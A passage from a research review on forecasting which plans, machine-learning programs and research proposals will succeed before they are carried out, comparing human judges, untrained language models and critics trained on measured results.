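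Noise pulls every method's score towards 50%. If a critic picks the truly better plan with probability a, and the trial's label is right with probability q, the critic's measured accuracy is

m = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q),

provided that their errors are unrelated. Across both subjects, the users scored 54% and the agent 60%. If the labels are right 79% of the time, the true accuracies are about 57% and 67%. If most pairs are more like 80% against 70%, so that the labels are right only 66% of the time, the true accuracies rise to about 62% and 81%. The agent might therefore be a useful predictor after all, although a wrong choice would also cost less if the plans were that similar.

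Comparing users who received their preferred plan with those who did not is more robust, because it pools attempts across all the questions in a subject. If plans typically differed by 20 percentage points and users picked the better one 80% of the time, those who received their preferred plan would be right 12 points more often, a difference the study would almost certainly have detected. If users picked the better plan only 57% of the time, the advantage would be about 3 points and could easily have gone undetected. The result therefore rules out a strong ability to pick helpful plans, but users may still do slightly better than chance.

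More executions per plan would reduce the noise, but the largest gap in the study's case against critics is the set of models it tested. All date from 2024 or earlier, and none had learned from records of which plans helped people. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that other models might agree better with the users' results, and suggest testing reward models trained on helpfulness. Their results are strong evidence against using preferences as a substitute for execution, but provide little evidence about what a critic could learn from execution.

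### Other comparisons of preference with measured benefit

An earlier study by much the same team found a similar gap in education. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2024) gave 45 students AI-written memory aids for difficult English words, such as linking "benevolent" to "benefit". A flashcard app recorded how many attempts each student needed to learn a word. The aid that students chose as more helpful led to faster learning in only 24 of 59 pairs (41%). The aid they rated higher did so in 37 of 73 pairs (51%). Both results are compatible with guessing, but the researchers had on average fewer than four judgements or learning records per pair, so noise may hide a real ability to choose.

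In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 participants programming tasks. They randomly assigned most of them to work without AI or with one of several language models, which either completed code as participants typed or answered questions in a chat. They added a group with GPT-4o later. Participants without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Code completions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 | Time per task compared with no AI |
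|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds more |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds less |

Programmers accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and rated it lowest, but they worked faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. They complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code, and its chat replies took about twice as long to arrive. Three models are too few to show a general pattern, and the 64-second saving could be due to chance. In the chat groups, though, programmers with the larger CodeLlama model were 23% faster than those with the smaller one (95% interval 3% to 39%).

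Two measures that are easier to collect predicted productivity better than preference did in this study. The models' scores on standard coding tests, which involve no users, broadly predicted which models would make programmers more productive, but not by how much. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b on one such test, while programmers who chatted with it were only 8% faster, a difference within the margin of error. Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later. Programmers kept more of the suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b than from CodeLlama-7b, in line with the time savings. Developers may therefore learn something about helpfulness from what people do with advice, even when they can't run a full trial.

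Asking people for their opinion after they have used a model is less dependable. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six language models on an image, a job-application message and humorous acronyms. They first saw a page that described the model accurately, or as stronger or weaker than it was. GPT-5 graded the work, and its quality depended on the real model, not the description. But the description still influenced people's opinions of the model after all three tasks.

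Those opinions changed most when the model had exceeded or fallen short of people's expectations, or when their confidence in working with it had changed. The quality of their work did not significantly predict the change, though a study of this size could miss a weak link. A developer who pays people to carry out plans should therefore record both what they achieve and how satisfied they are.

Language models can also be poor at predicting satisfaction. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built an AI research assistant that tailors literature reports to its user. It did well in tests with artificial users and AI judges. In interviews, 21 real users were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but they found nine kinds of error that had not shown up in the tests, such as overstating the user's expertise. When the researchers asked AI judges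 to predict the users' ratings, no judge did better than a rule that always gave the most common rating. The researchers did not measure whether the reports improved anyone's research.

### A critic that learned from measured benefit

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that not every plan needs to be tried on people. The paper studies how to help programmers repair faulty AI-written solutions to difficult coding problems. A language model can split such a solution into smaller functions, each with a stated purpose, and some splits make the fault much easier to find. Like a plan, the split guides a person through a task that the model cannot complete itself.

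The researchers recruited 30 programmers and measured how much each version helped by its assistive value,

η = ∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt,

where s(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after t minutes of repair. This is the area under a graph of the program's quality over time, so it rewards both speed and success. Suppose a program starts out passing 40% of its tests and the programmer has an hour. If it stays at 40% until a complete repair after 10 minutes, η is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. If the repair comes after 40 minutes, η is 0.4 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 36.

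Wen and colleagues then tested who could predict which of two versions would have the higher value. They first gave some language models five example pairs, with programmers' comments on what had helped or hindered them.

| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| People who read both versions without repairing them | 49.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo without examples | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with examples | 62.5% |
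| GPT-4 without examples | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 78.1% |

People's judgement was again no better than guessing, which supports Balepur and colleagues' criticism of preferences. But GPT-4 predicted the benefit to people much better, and improved further after seeing a few measured results. Finding out which version helps people therefore doesn't always require testing both.

A system that included this critic also helped programmers. On 30 new problems, less experienced programmers fully repaired 19 programs with the system and 9 without it. Experts repaired 27 with it and 17 without it. Other parts of the system criticised and rewrote the versions before the critic chose among them, so the gain does not measure the critic's effect alone.

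The 78% accuracy may not carry over to ordinary plans. Wen and colleagues chose example pairs whose measured benefits differed substantially, and if the test pairs were equally clear-cut, they were easier to judge than the pairs in Planorama. GPT-4 was also given the program that people had to repair, and language models have extensive knowledge of code. In the Auckland Aces example, success depended on how a search tool responded, which the plan did not show.

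### Why preferences still matter

Balepur and colleagues still want developers to consider preferences. They warn that training only on measured benefit could make a model paternalistic, and they suggest adapting helpful plans to the user's taste. The study of memory aids raises a more serious concern, which is that a model trained only on test results may come to produce bizarre or offensive associations because these can make a word easier to remember. The researchers therefore combined choices, ratings and learning speed into a single estimate of how good each memory aid was.

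For many requests, it is also unclear what result to record. Planorama used questions with one right answer and a three-minute limit. Balepur and colleagues note that helpfulness is much harder to measure for tasks such as writing, where they suggest relying more on experts, like teachers for learning materials. They also propose teaching judges to ignore superficial features, sending only selected cases to real users, and building AI agents that imitate users better.

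How much people like a plan can affect its measured benefit. Planorama's users received money or course credit for working through the questions, and most followed the plan they were given. Outside a study, people can abandon a plan that looks tedious or unfamiliar, however well it works for those who finish it. A trial meant to measure how much a plan helps in ordinary use would have to include the people who gave up on it.

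## How well models pick the better program before it is run

Computer programs offer a cleaner test of forecasting than plans for people do. A program is a plan that a computer follows exactly, and researchers can run every candidate to find out which is better, whereas Balepur and colleagues inferred the better plan from a handful of people in Planorama.

### A collection of executed programs

Zheng and colleagues collected programs that two AI agents, AIDE and AutoMind, had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. The tasks come from public competitions and include removing stains from scanned documents, working out which of three horror writers wrote a passage, and predicting the air pressure in a ventilator. Each program trains a model on the supplied data and makes predictions for a hidden test set, and its score on that set measures its quality. The researchers kept 895 programs, paired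 those written for the same task, and discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, which left 18,438 pairs.

They then gave each pair to language models that had no special training for the job, along with the task description and a report on the data. To produce the report, GPT-5.1 wrote code to compute statistics, a human expert checked that the code had run properly, and GPT-5.1 put the results into words. For example, a report might include a warning that only 8.5% of the cases are positive, so plain accuracy is a poor measure of success.

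DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, while a rule that always chose the more complex program scored 50.8%. Results varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek was right on 76% of pairs for matching phrases from patents, but on only 49% for predicting volcanic eruptions. Accuracy within the Qwen family of models levelled off at about 30 billion parameters.

The data report accounted for about two-fifths of DeepSeek's lead over guessing. The model picked the better program 56.7% of the time with only the task description and the code, 59.0% with raw statistics added, and 61.3% with the data report. When irrelevant information replaced the report, accuracy was 56.8%, so the gain did not come from a longer prompt.

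Picking the best of several programs is harder than picking the better of two:

| Programs to choose from | DeepSeek names the best one | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 33% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 25% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 20% |

Zheng and colleagues interpret the fall in accuracy as an inability to judge many programs consistently. Much of it comes from having more wrong options to choose from, since the accuracy of random guessing falls even faster. But an agent that used such forecasts to choose among five programs would miss the best one more than two-thirds of the time.

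Running the programs is also an imperfect way to predict which will do better on the hidden test. An agent cannot see that test set while it works, so it scores each program on validation data set aside from the training set. The program with the higher validation score also won on the hidden test in only 72.2% of pairs.

To test whether a weak forecast was still useful, the researchers built ForeAgent, a version of AIDE that writes ten candidate improvements at a time, has DeepSeek compare them in pairs, and runs only the winner. On five scientific tasks, with three attempts at each, ForeAgent reached its best results in about a sixth of AIDE's time and explored 3.2 times as many programs. On average, it beat 73.9% of the human competitors, compared with 69.5% for AIDE. This gain in quality is less well supported than the gain in speed, because four-fifths of it came from one task, spotting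 cacti in aerial photographs. On the other four tasks, ForeAgent tied AIDE on two, did slightly better on one and slightly worse on one.

### A critic trained on the results

The models in that study had to rely on what they had already learned about machine learning. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, instead trained a critic, ForeCritic, on the results of running the programs. They started from Kev-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. Training on 5,000 of the executed pairs took just over four hours on eight graphics processors.

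On 12,438 other pairs, ForeCritic picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for Kev-9B before the training. Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model of the same size, scored 53.1% on most of the same pairs, even when it reasoned first. Removing the data report lowered ForeCritic's accuracy by less than one percentage point, probably because it had already learned in training what works on each dataset.

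The 79.4% includes some help from memory. Each program appears in about 41 pairs, so a critic that has seen a program win often in training can favour it in new pairs without judging its code. The published totals allow the result to be split by how many of the two programs were familiar:

| Programs seen in training | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,442 | 81.5% |
| One | 5,495 | 77.7% |
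| Neither | 501 | 71.5% |

The last row is the best estimate of how well ForeCritic judges new programs for familiar tasks. Lee and colleagues point out that Kev-9B also did worse on these pairs (48.1%), so they may be harder than the rest. ForeCritic's 71.5% is still far better than the untrained models' results, and close to the 72.2% from validation scores, which take hours to compute.

ForeCritic's probabilities were also well calibrated. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, and a simple rescaling reduced this to 1.6. In 38% of pairs, it gave one program at least a 90% chance of being better, and it was right on 95.2% of those pairs. On the remaining 62%, it was right about 70% of the time. Kev-9B's confidence averaged 89%, but it was right on barely more than half of the pairs. Rescaling fixed its calibration but left it with no forecast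 above 60%, so its forecasts were of little use for deciding which programs to skip.

An accuracy of 79% instead of 61% matters more than it may seem when an agent chooses from many candidates. Lee and colleagues work this out for an idealised case in which the programs' true quality and the critic's scores both follow bell curves. If their correlation is ρ, the critic's pairwise accuracy is

p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

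and the program with the highest score among K candidates is better than the average candidate by

ρ × σ × e_K,

where σ is the spread in quality and e_K is the average maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. An accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.35, and 79.4% to 0.80. With eight candidates, e_K is 1.42, so the weaker critic gains 0.50σ and the stronger one 1.14σ. The weaker critic would need 907 candidates to catch up.

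### Three agents that skipped most of their runs

The researchers then used ForeCritic inside three agents, on ten tasks from the MLE-Dojo collection. Two of the agents, AIDE and ML-Master, normally run every program they write. With ForeCritic, they instead relied on its estimate of whether a new program would beat the best one so far, and ran only the program they submitted, plus any repairs it needed. In the third, ForeAgent, ForeCritic replaced the language model that compared candidates. As a control, the researchers tried Jev, a general decision model that was right on only 56.0% of the corpus pairs.

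| Mean score (and minutes per task) | AIDE | ML-Master | ForeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's usual method | 0.600 (52.7) | 0.616 (61.9) | 0.527 (68.5) |
| With Jev | 0.499 (12.3) | 0.484 (14.0) | 0.472 (34.9) |
| With ForeCritic | 0.599 (12.1) | 0.609 (8.3) | 0.607 (14.7) |

ForeCritic made the agents 4.4 to 7.5 times faster. Jev saved nearly as much time in AIDE, but the average score fell. This suggests that any fast critic can save time but will harm the results if it is inaccurate.

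The scores are weaker evidence than the times. Each agent made only one scored run per task, so luck may explain some of the differences. The averages also combine different measures, and on three of the ten tasks a lower number is better. So an average could stay the same even if one task improved and another got worse, and the rise in ForeAgent's average does not prove that its programs improved.

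All 26 tasks in the main test had appeared in training, so the 79.4% does not measure accuracy on new kinds of task. The MLE-Dojo tasks are a small test of that, because only one of the ten was in ForeCritic's training data. On 91 pairs of programs that ForeAgent had run for these tasks, ForeCritic was right in 70.3% of its judgements, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer general model, was right in 63.7%. The difference could be due to chance. ForeCritic's choice also changed for 22 of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two programs.

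A critic trained only on which program wins also ignores the size of the win. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with two programs. One always scores 0.60. The other scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program wins slightly more often, so a perfect critic would choose it, although its average score is only 0.31. A critic of plans could make the same mistake by choosing advice that usually saves a little time but sometimes fails completely.

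### Why a predicted run adds no evidence

ForeCritic chooses between programs directly, while a world model first generates an expected result of running them, such as a training log, and then chooses based on that result. Lee and colleagues prove that generating a result first cannot beat the best direct choice.

1. The forecaster has the task description, the data report and both programs. Given this information, A has a chance η_A of scoring higher, and B has the remaining chance, η_B.
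2. A world model uses the same information to generate a predicted run of each program. On the basis of these predictions, it picks A with probability π_A and B with probability π_B.
3. Once the inputs are fixed, the predicted runs are independent of the real ones. This is the theorem's assumption.
4. The chance of picking the winner is therefore π_A × η_A + π_B × η_B.
5. This is a weighted average of η_A and η_B, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. A forecaster that always picks the likelier winner reaches that limit.

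If program A has a 70% chance of winning and the world model picks A four times out of five, the model is right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62). Always picking A would be right 70% of the time.

The assumption in step 3 holds for a model of any size, however long it reasons. It fails if the forecaster gathers new evidence, for example by training both programs on a small sample of the data. But that is a partial execution, and it takes some of the time and compute of a full run.

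Real models fall below the ceiling that the theorem sets for ideal forecasters. A model may not immediately infer what its inputs imply, and reasoning about the run can bring it closer to the ceiling. How much this helps a given model has to be measured. Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 55.9% to 61.3%, while Lee and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3.5-9B's by only 0.3 percentage points.

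### Errors that grow with the length of a run

Lee and colleagues give a second argument against simulating a run, which concerns the errors a world model makes on the way. Suppose a run has H stages, such as loading the data, several rounds of training and a final evaluation. At each stage, the world model's probability for any event may be wrong by up to ε. The next stage starts from this slightly wrong prediction and can add another error of up to ε, so after H stages the total can reach Hε, though never more than 1. If the final judgement of the predicted result can be wrong by ε_eval, then

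error in the expected score ≤ min(1, Hε) + ε_eval,

on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.02 per stage can grow to 0.40 over twenty stages. A direct forecast has errors too, but they don't build up from stage to stage.

The formula gives the worst case, and real errors can grow for reasons that are easier to fix. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) tested a language model trained to write out each command a program executes and the values of its variables afterwards. On a task that repeatedly reshuffled the values of five variables, the model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at every step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps. Most failures had come from the model writing the wrong next command, which made every later value wrong.

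Predicting each step more accurately doesn't guarantee better decisions. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The least accurate version was by far the best at planning a route to distant goals, while the two more accurate ones did worse than random actions.

World models can also learn the wrong thing from a log, because most of a log has nothing to do with the final score. In an artificial example by Lee and colleagues, program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%. Ten irrelevant messages can also appear in each log, each with a probability of 10% for A and 90% for B. A crude world model that has to describe each program by a single rate will estimate (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 for A and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85 for B, so it will always choose B, the worse program. A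 more flexible model could avoid this by learning a separate rate for success, but the example shows why the ability to predict logs differs from the ability to choose the better program.

### What a predicted log is still good for

A world model can still be useful, especially if it has learned from many real runs. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 500,000 runs of programs for 17 machine-learning tasks. Given a program, the model predicts its printed output, including error messages and the validation score. Its prediction matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general model. It predicted every syntax error, which is visible in the code, but was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

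An agent can learn what to repair from an error message, but not from a prediction that program A will beat program B. Ko and colleagues tested the value of this extra detail by giving an agent four candidate programs and asking it to combine their ideas into a new one. The new programs beat 20.6% of human competitors on average when the agent saw the candidates' predicted outputs as well as their code, and 14.0% when it saw only the code. When a language model only had to choose one of the four, its choices beat an average of 15.4% of competitors with predicted outputs and 13.0% without, a difference small enough that it may be due to chance.

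This doesn't contradict the theorem. The agent's language model was below the ceiling, and the world model gave it knowledge it lacked, drawn from half a million runs. ForeCritic and MLE-World both learned from real executions, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other. ForeCritic needed far fewer executions, but it also makes a much narrower kind of prediction.

MLE-World lost most of its advantage over general models on new tasks. When Ko and colleagues tested it on three tasks they had left out of training, its predictions matched 53.3% of real outputs, compared with 42.1% for the best general model.

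### Coding agents that forecast their next check

An agent can also learn to forecast while it works by comparing each prediction with what happens next. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents to do this while they repair faults in real software. Before each action, the agent summarizes the situation in one sentence, predicts whether the next check will pass, and states whether it trusts the prediction. The software then runs, showing whether the agent was right. This is meant to catch repairs that fix the reported fault but break something else.

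The training rewards the agent by α when it trusts a correct prediction and penalizes it by γ when it trusts a wrong one. If the prediction is right with probability p, trusting it has a positive expected reward when αp > γ(1 − p), or p > γ/(α + γ). If the penalty is three times the reward, for example, p must exceed 75%. The agent also receives a small fixed penalty when it declines to trust a prediction, which lowers this threshold slightly and discourages it from always declining.

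During reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter agent's forecasts rose from 44% to 69%. Some of this rise may reflect easier forecasts, because checks pass more often as the agent gets better at programming. The agent fixed 57.2% of the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set, compared with 51.0% for an agent trained the same way but without forecasts. About half of this gain remained when Ge and colleagues kept the forecasts but removed the rewards for judging well when to trust them.

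Using the forecasts to choose between actions helped less. When the agent predicted that a check would fail or had low confidence in its prediction, it wrote three alternatives and carried out the one with the best forecast. This raised the result from 57.2% to 57.8%, though smaller agents gained 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from training the agent to predict consequences, which required a real execution to check each forecast.

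### What carries over to plans for people

In ForeCritic, Kev-9B picked the better program in 54.5% of pairs before it learned from executions, about as often as Planorama's reward models were right about plans. Training on 5,000 executed pairs raised this by 25 percentage points. The critics in Planorama did poorly, but none had learned from people's results, so a similar gain may be possible there. However, the conditions that made the training work for programs are hard to reproduce with people.

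Labels for programs are easy to collect because each program needs to run only once to be compared with every other program for the same task. To collect similar labels for plans, researchers might have 30 people try each of 895 plans. At Planorama's rate of 91 cents per execution, this would cost about $24,000, which a large developer can easily afford. But 26 questions would have about 34 plans each, and a person could follow only one plan per question, so each question would need more than 1,000 people. Tasks that take days instead of minutes would cost far more.

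A program also usually gets nearly the same score when it is run again on the same data, so the label saying which of two programs is better is rarely wrong once near-ties are removed. A person may fail with the better plan because of an arithmetic slip, so a critic that learns from single attempts has to learn from noisier labels. People's requests are also more varied than 26 competition tasks, which makes the weak evidence on new tasks a greater concern.

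ForeCritic needed no information about the executor, because a computer executes every program in the same way. When people carry out a plan, the better choice can depend on who they are. Suppose plan A works better for 80% of beginners and plan B for 80% of experts, and half of the users belong to each group. A critic given the user's group can pick the better plan 80% of the time, but one given only the two plans can do no better than 50%, however many executions it was trained on.

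## How well experts and models judge research plans before the experiments

A computer can test a machine-learning program in hours, but a scientist may need months to carry out a research proposal. Funders and laboratories therefore choose among proposals mostly by reading them, and a good forecast would save them far more than it would save a programmer. Proposals also resemble the plans in Planorama more than programs do, because the person carrying out a proposal can misunderstand it, improve it or run out of time.

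### Ideas scored before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much opinions of a research idea change after someone carries it out. The ideas came from an earlier study, and expert reviewers had already scored them. Experts in natural language processing wrote some of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. All were new ways of prompting a language model, for example to reduce bias or improve factual accuracy.

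The researchers then recruited 43 people to carry out the ideas. These people had published an average of about 15 papers. Each person named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without being told whether a human or a model had written it. Nineteen people got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they could change details such as the datasets but not the core method. The work took 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source.

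The executors earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers earned $50 per review. Each result therefore cost about $2,900, excluding computing, or about 3,000 times as much as an execution in Planorama.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
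| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers who read only the ideas rated the AI ones higher than the human ones on all four measures. Once the projects were complete, the human ideas scored higher on all four, but with 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. There is much firmer evidence that scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ones, as this difference was significant on every measure.

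Subtracting 1.9 points from the expected effectiveness of every AI idea would correct the average but would not show which AI ideas work. Expected effectiveness correlated with final effectiveness at only 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ideas. By the formula that Lee and colleagues applied to critics of programs, these correlations correspond to picking the better of two ideas 55% and 51% of the time. But the samples are small, and the 95% interval for the AI ideas' correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so reviewers may have had some foresight that the study could not detect. Each idea also had only one executor, so a good idea executed badly would look like a bad forecast.

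The reviewers' comments help explain the fall in scores. Many who read only the idea gave it credit because they assumed the method would work. One wrote of a proposal to reduce social bias, "This is pretty hard to predict", and added that it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished work nearly always considered the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that readers of the ideas had overlooked.

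Some AI ideas also proposed more than the executors could carry out. One was appealing largely because it included a study with native speakers of several languages, but the executor replaced the study with automatic grading to save time and money. Executors replaced human evaluations this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

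### Predicting which method won

Reviewers' scores are opinions, even when given after the experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) checked predictions against measured results instead. A forecaster reads a research goal and descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks.

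1. They collected papers from major AI conferences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract the methods and results.
2. The model wrote a summary of each method without its results. For older methods used as a comparison, it worked from the original paper, because authors often describe their competitors briefly or unfavourably.
3. The researchers paired only methods that the same paper had compared, so that both had faced similar test conditions.
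4. The method that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Students checked the test pairs against the papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

The forecaster was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a tool that searched for and summarized related papers. It was right on 51.9% of the test pairs before training and 77% after training on the outcomes. Training it to write out its reasoning first did not help, probably because it had little sound reasoning to learn from. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 45% to 53.7% with the same training data.

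The scoring rule may understate the untrained models' ability. Wen and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted the answer as wrong if the two predictions disagreed, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, not 50%. GPT-4.1 may have had some ability before training that was hidden by its sensitivity to order, and part of the 25-point gain may come from answering more consistently.

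The researchers also asked 25 language-processing experts to judge 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human figure to 60%, but those experts were picked after their results were known. The system's seven-pair lead could be due to chance, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the 77% on the full test. The experts' results do suggest that even specialists gain little foresight from studying a pair of ideas for nine minutes. The experts sided with their own majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

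### Whether the answers leaked

A model can appear to forecast a result it has already read. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues made sure each test pair included at least one method published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they limited the search tool to earlier papers.

They also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won, and it held up when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing descriptions. A language model then proposed hundreds of other features that the system might favour, such as a narrow focus on one task, and 289 of them were common enough to test. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% when the loser did. It may therefore rely on such features to some extent, but it can often pick the winner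 even when the loser has more of them.

The hardest test used unpublished work. The researchers drew 33 pairs from the projects in the execution study, each comparing a new idea with the method it was meant to improve on. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6%). The 95% interval, about 47% to 78%, includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the system's accuracy on published work.

Even with these checks, the summaries may reflect hindsight. They came from finished papers, and authors often revise a method as results come in, so a summary may describe the version that worked rather than the earlier version a funder would have to judge. The unpublished pairs have this weakness too, but less so, because the executors could not change the core method.

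*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) repeats the approach with results from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their benchmark scores. Inexpensive models trained on these results did at least as well as leading general models. The paper covers only language processing and does not show whether the forecasts help anyone choose better projects.

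### Matching an expert's opinion

Much research has no benchmark that could show which project did best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where a project's value may depend on risks from systems that do not exist yet. It used experts' preferences as the correct answers, so it measured agreement with experts and did not directly measure which project would succeed.

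Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements that the researchers called strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

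Human expert performance was estimated by comparing these labels with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The two agreed 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals. The 77% therefore measures consensus on pairs chosen for being clear-cut, and it could be just as high if the experts shared the same mistaken expectations.

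The best of 19 language models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. This is barely distinguishable from luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence of real skill.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

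Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human experts.

A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers, who spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models, which could not search the web. More time might help with some of the disagreements. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal and 9% because someone did not know of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that an experiment could test, such as how well a technique would generalize. A further 21% came from different views on how much importance, novelty and tractability should count, which an experiment could not settle.

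Nobody has carried out the 50 proposals in the TASTE benchmark to check the experts' choices. The human proposals they were modelled on allowed for four months' work and up to $15,000 a month in computing, so running all 50 could cost $3 million in computing alone. Expert opinion is a cheaper substitute, and developers can already train models on this kind of judgment. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used a critic's feedback to teach a model to write experiment plans. But in the execution study, reviewers' opinions of an idea had little relation to its later scores, so a model's agreement with experts on TASTE may not show how well it predicts results.

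Two other benchmarks from 2026 need the same caution because neither directly measures whether a plan succeeds. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures whether models propose the work that researchers later chose to do, but that work may have failed, and ideas the researchers passed over might have succeeded.

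### Choosing experiments when results come back

Models look much stronger when they can learn from results along the way. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested them on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The model being tested described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out and reported the results. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

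The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, exceeded this standard, reaching the same scores with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Unlike on TASTE, scores on this test depend on what worked rather than what experts liked.

Jaffe and Sherburn's study measures more than forecasting, because a model that expects the wrong experiment to succeed loses only a few hours before it sees the result and tries something else. A funder who backs the wrong proposal may learn of the mistake a year later. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems whose results were quick and easy to check, which favours a researcher who can make many attempts.

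### Successes that reach print and failures that do not

A forecaster of research can be trained on thousands of published comparisons, many of them on the same benchmarks. No similar archive records what happens to people who follow everyday advice. Everyday advice is also harder to judge by a single test than research methods are, because two people who ask for the same plan may want different things from it.

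The published record is a biased sample, however, because researchers seldom write up ideas that failed. Suppose 40 of 100 new ideas beat the existing method, and researchers publish 80% of these successes but only 10% of the failures. Readers will see 32 successes and 6 failures. A critic that always predicted success for the new idea would be right on 84% of the published comparisons, but on only 40% of all 100 ideas. The test on newer and older methods suggests that Wen and colleagues' system did not rely on this rule, but it cannot show how well the system would judge the kinds of ideas that never get published.

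The projects in the execution study largely avoid this bias, because everyone who finished wrote a paper whatever the result. Of the 66 people who started, 23 dropped out, but only one because of the idea. Developers who pay people to follow plans can also record every failure. They would have far fewer examples than the research literature offers, but those examples would be much more representative.

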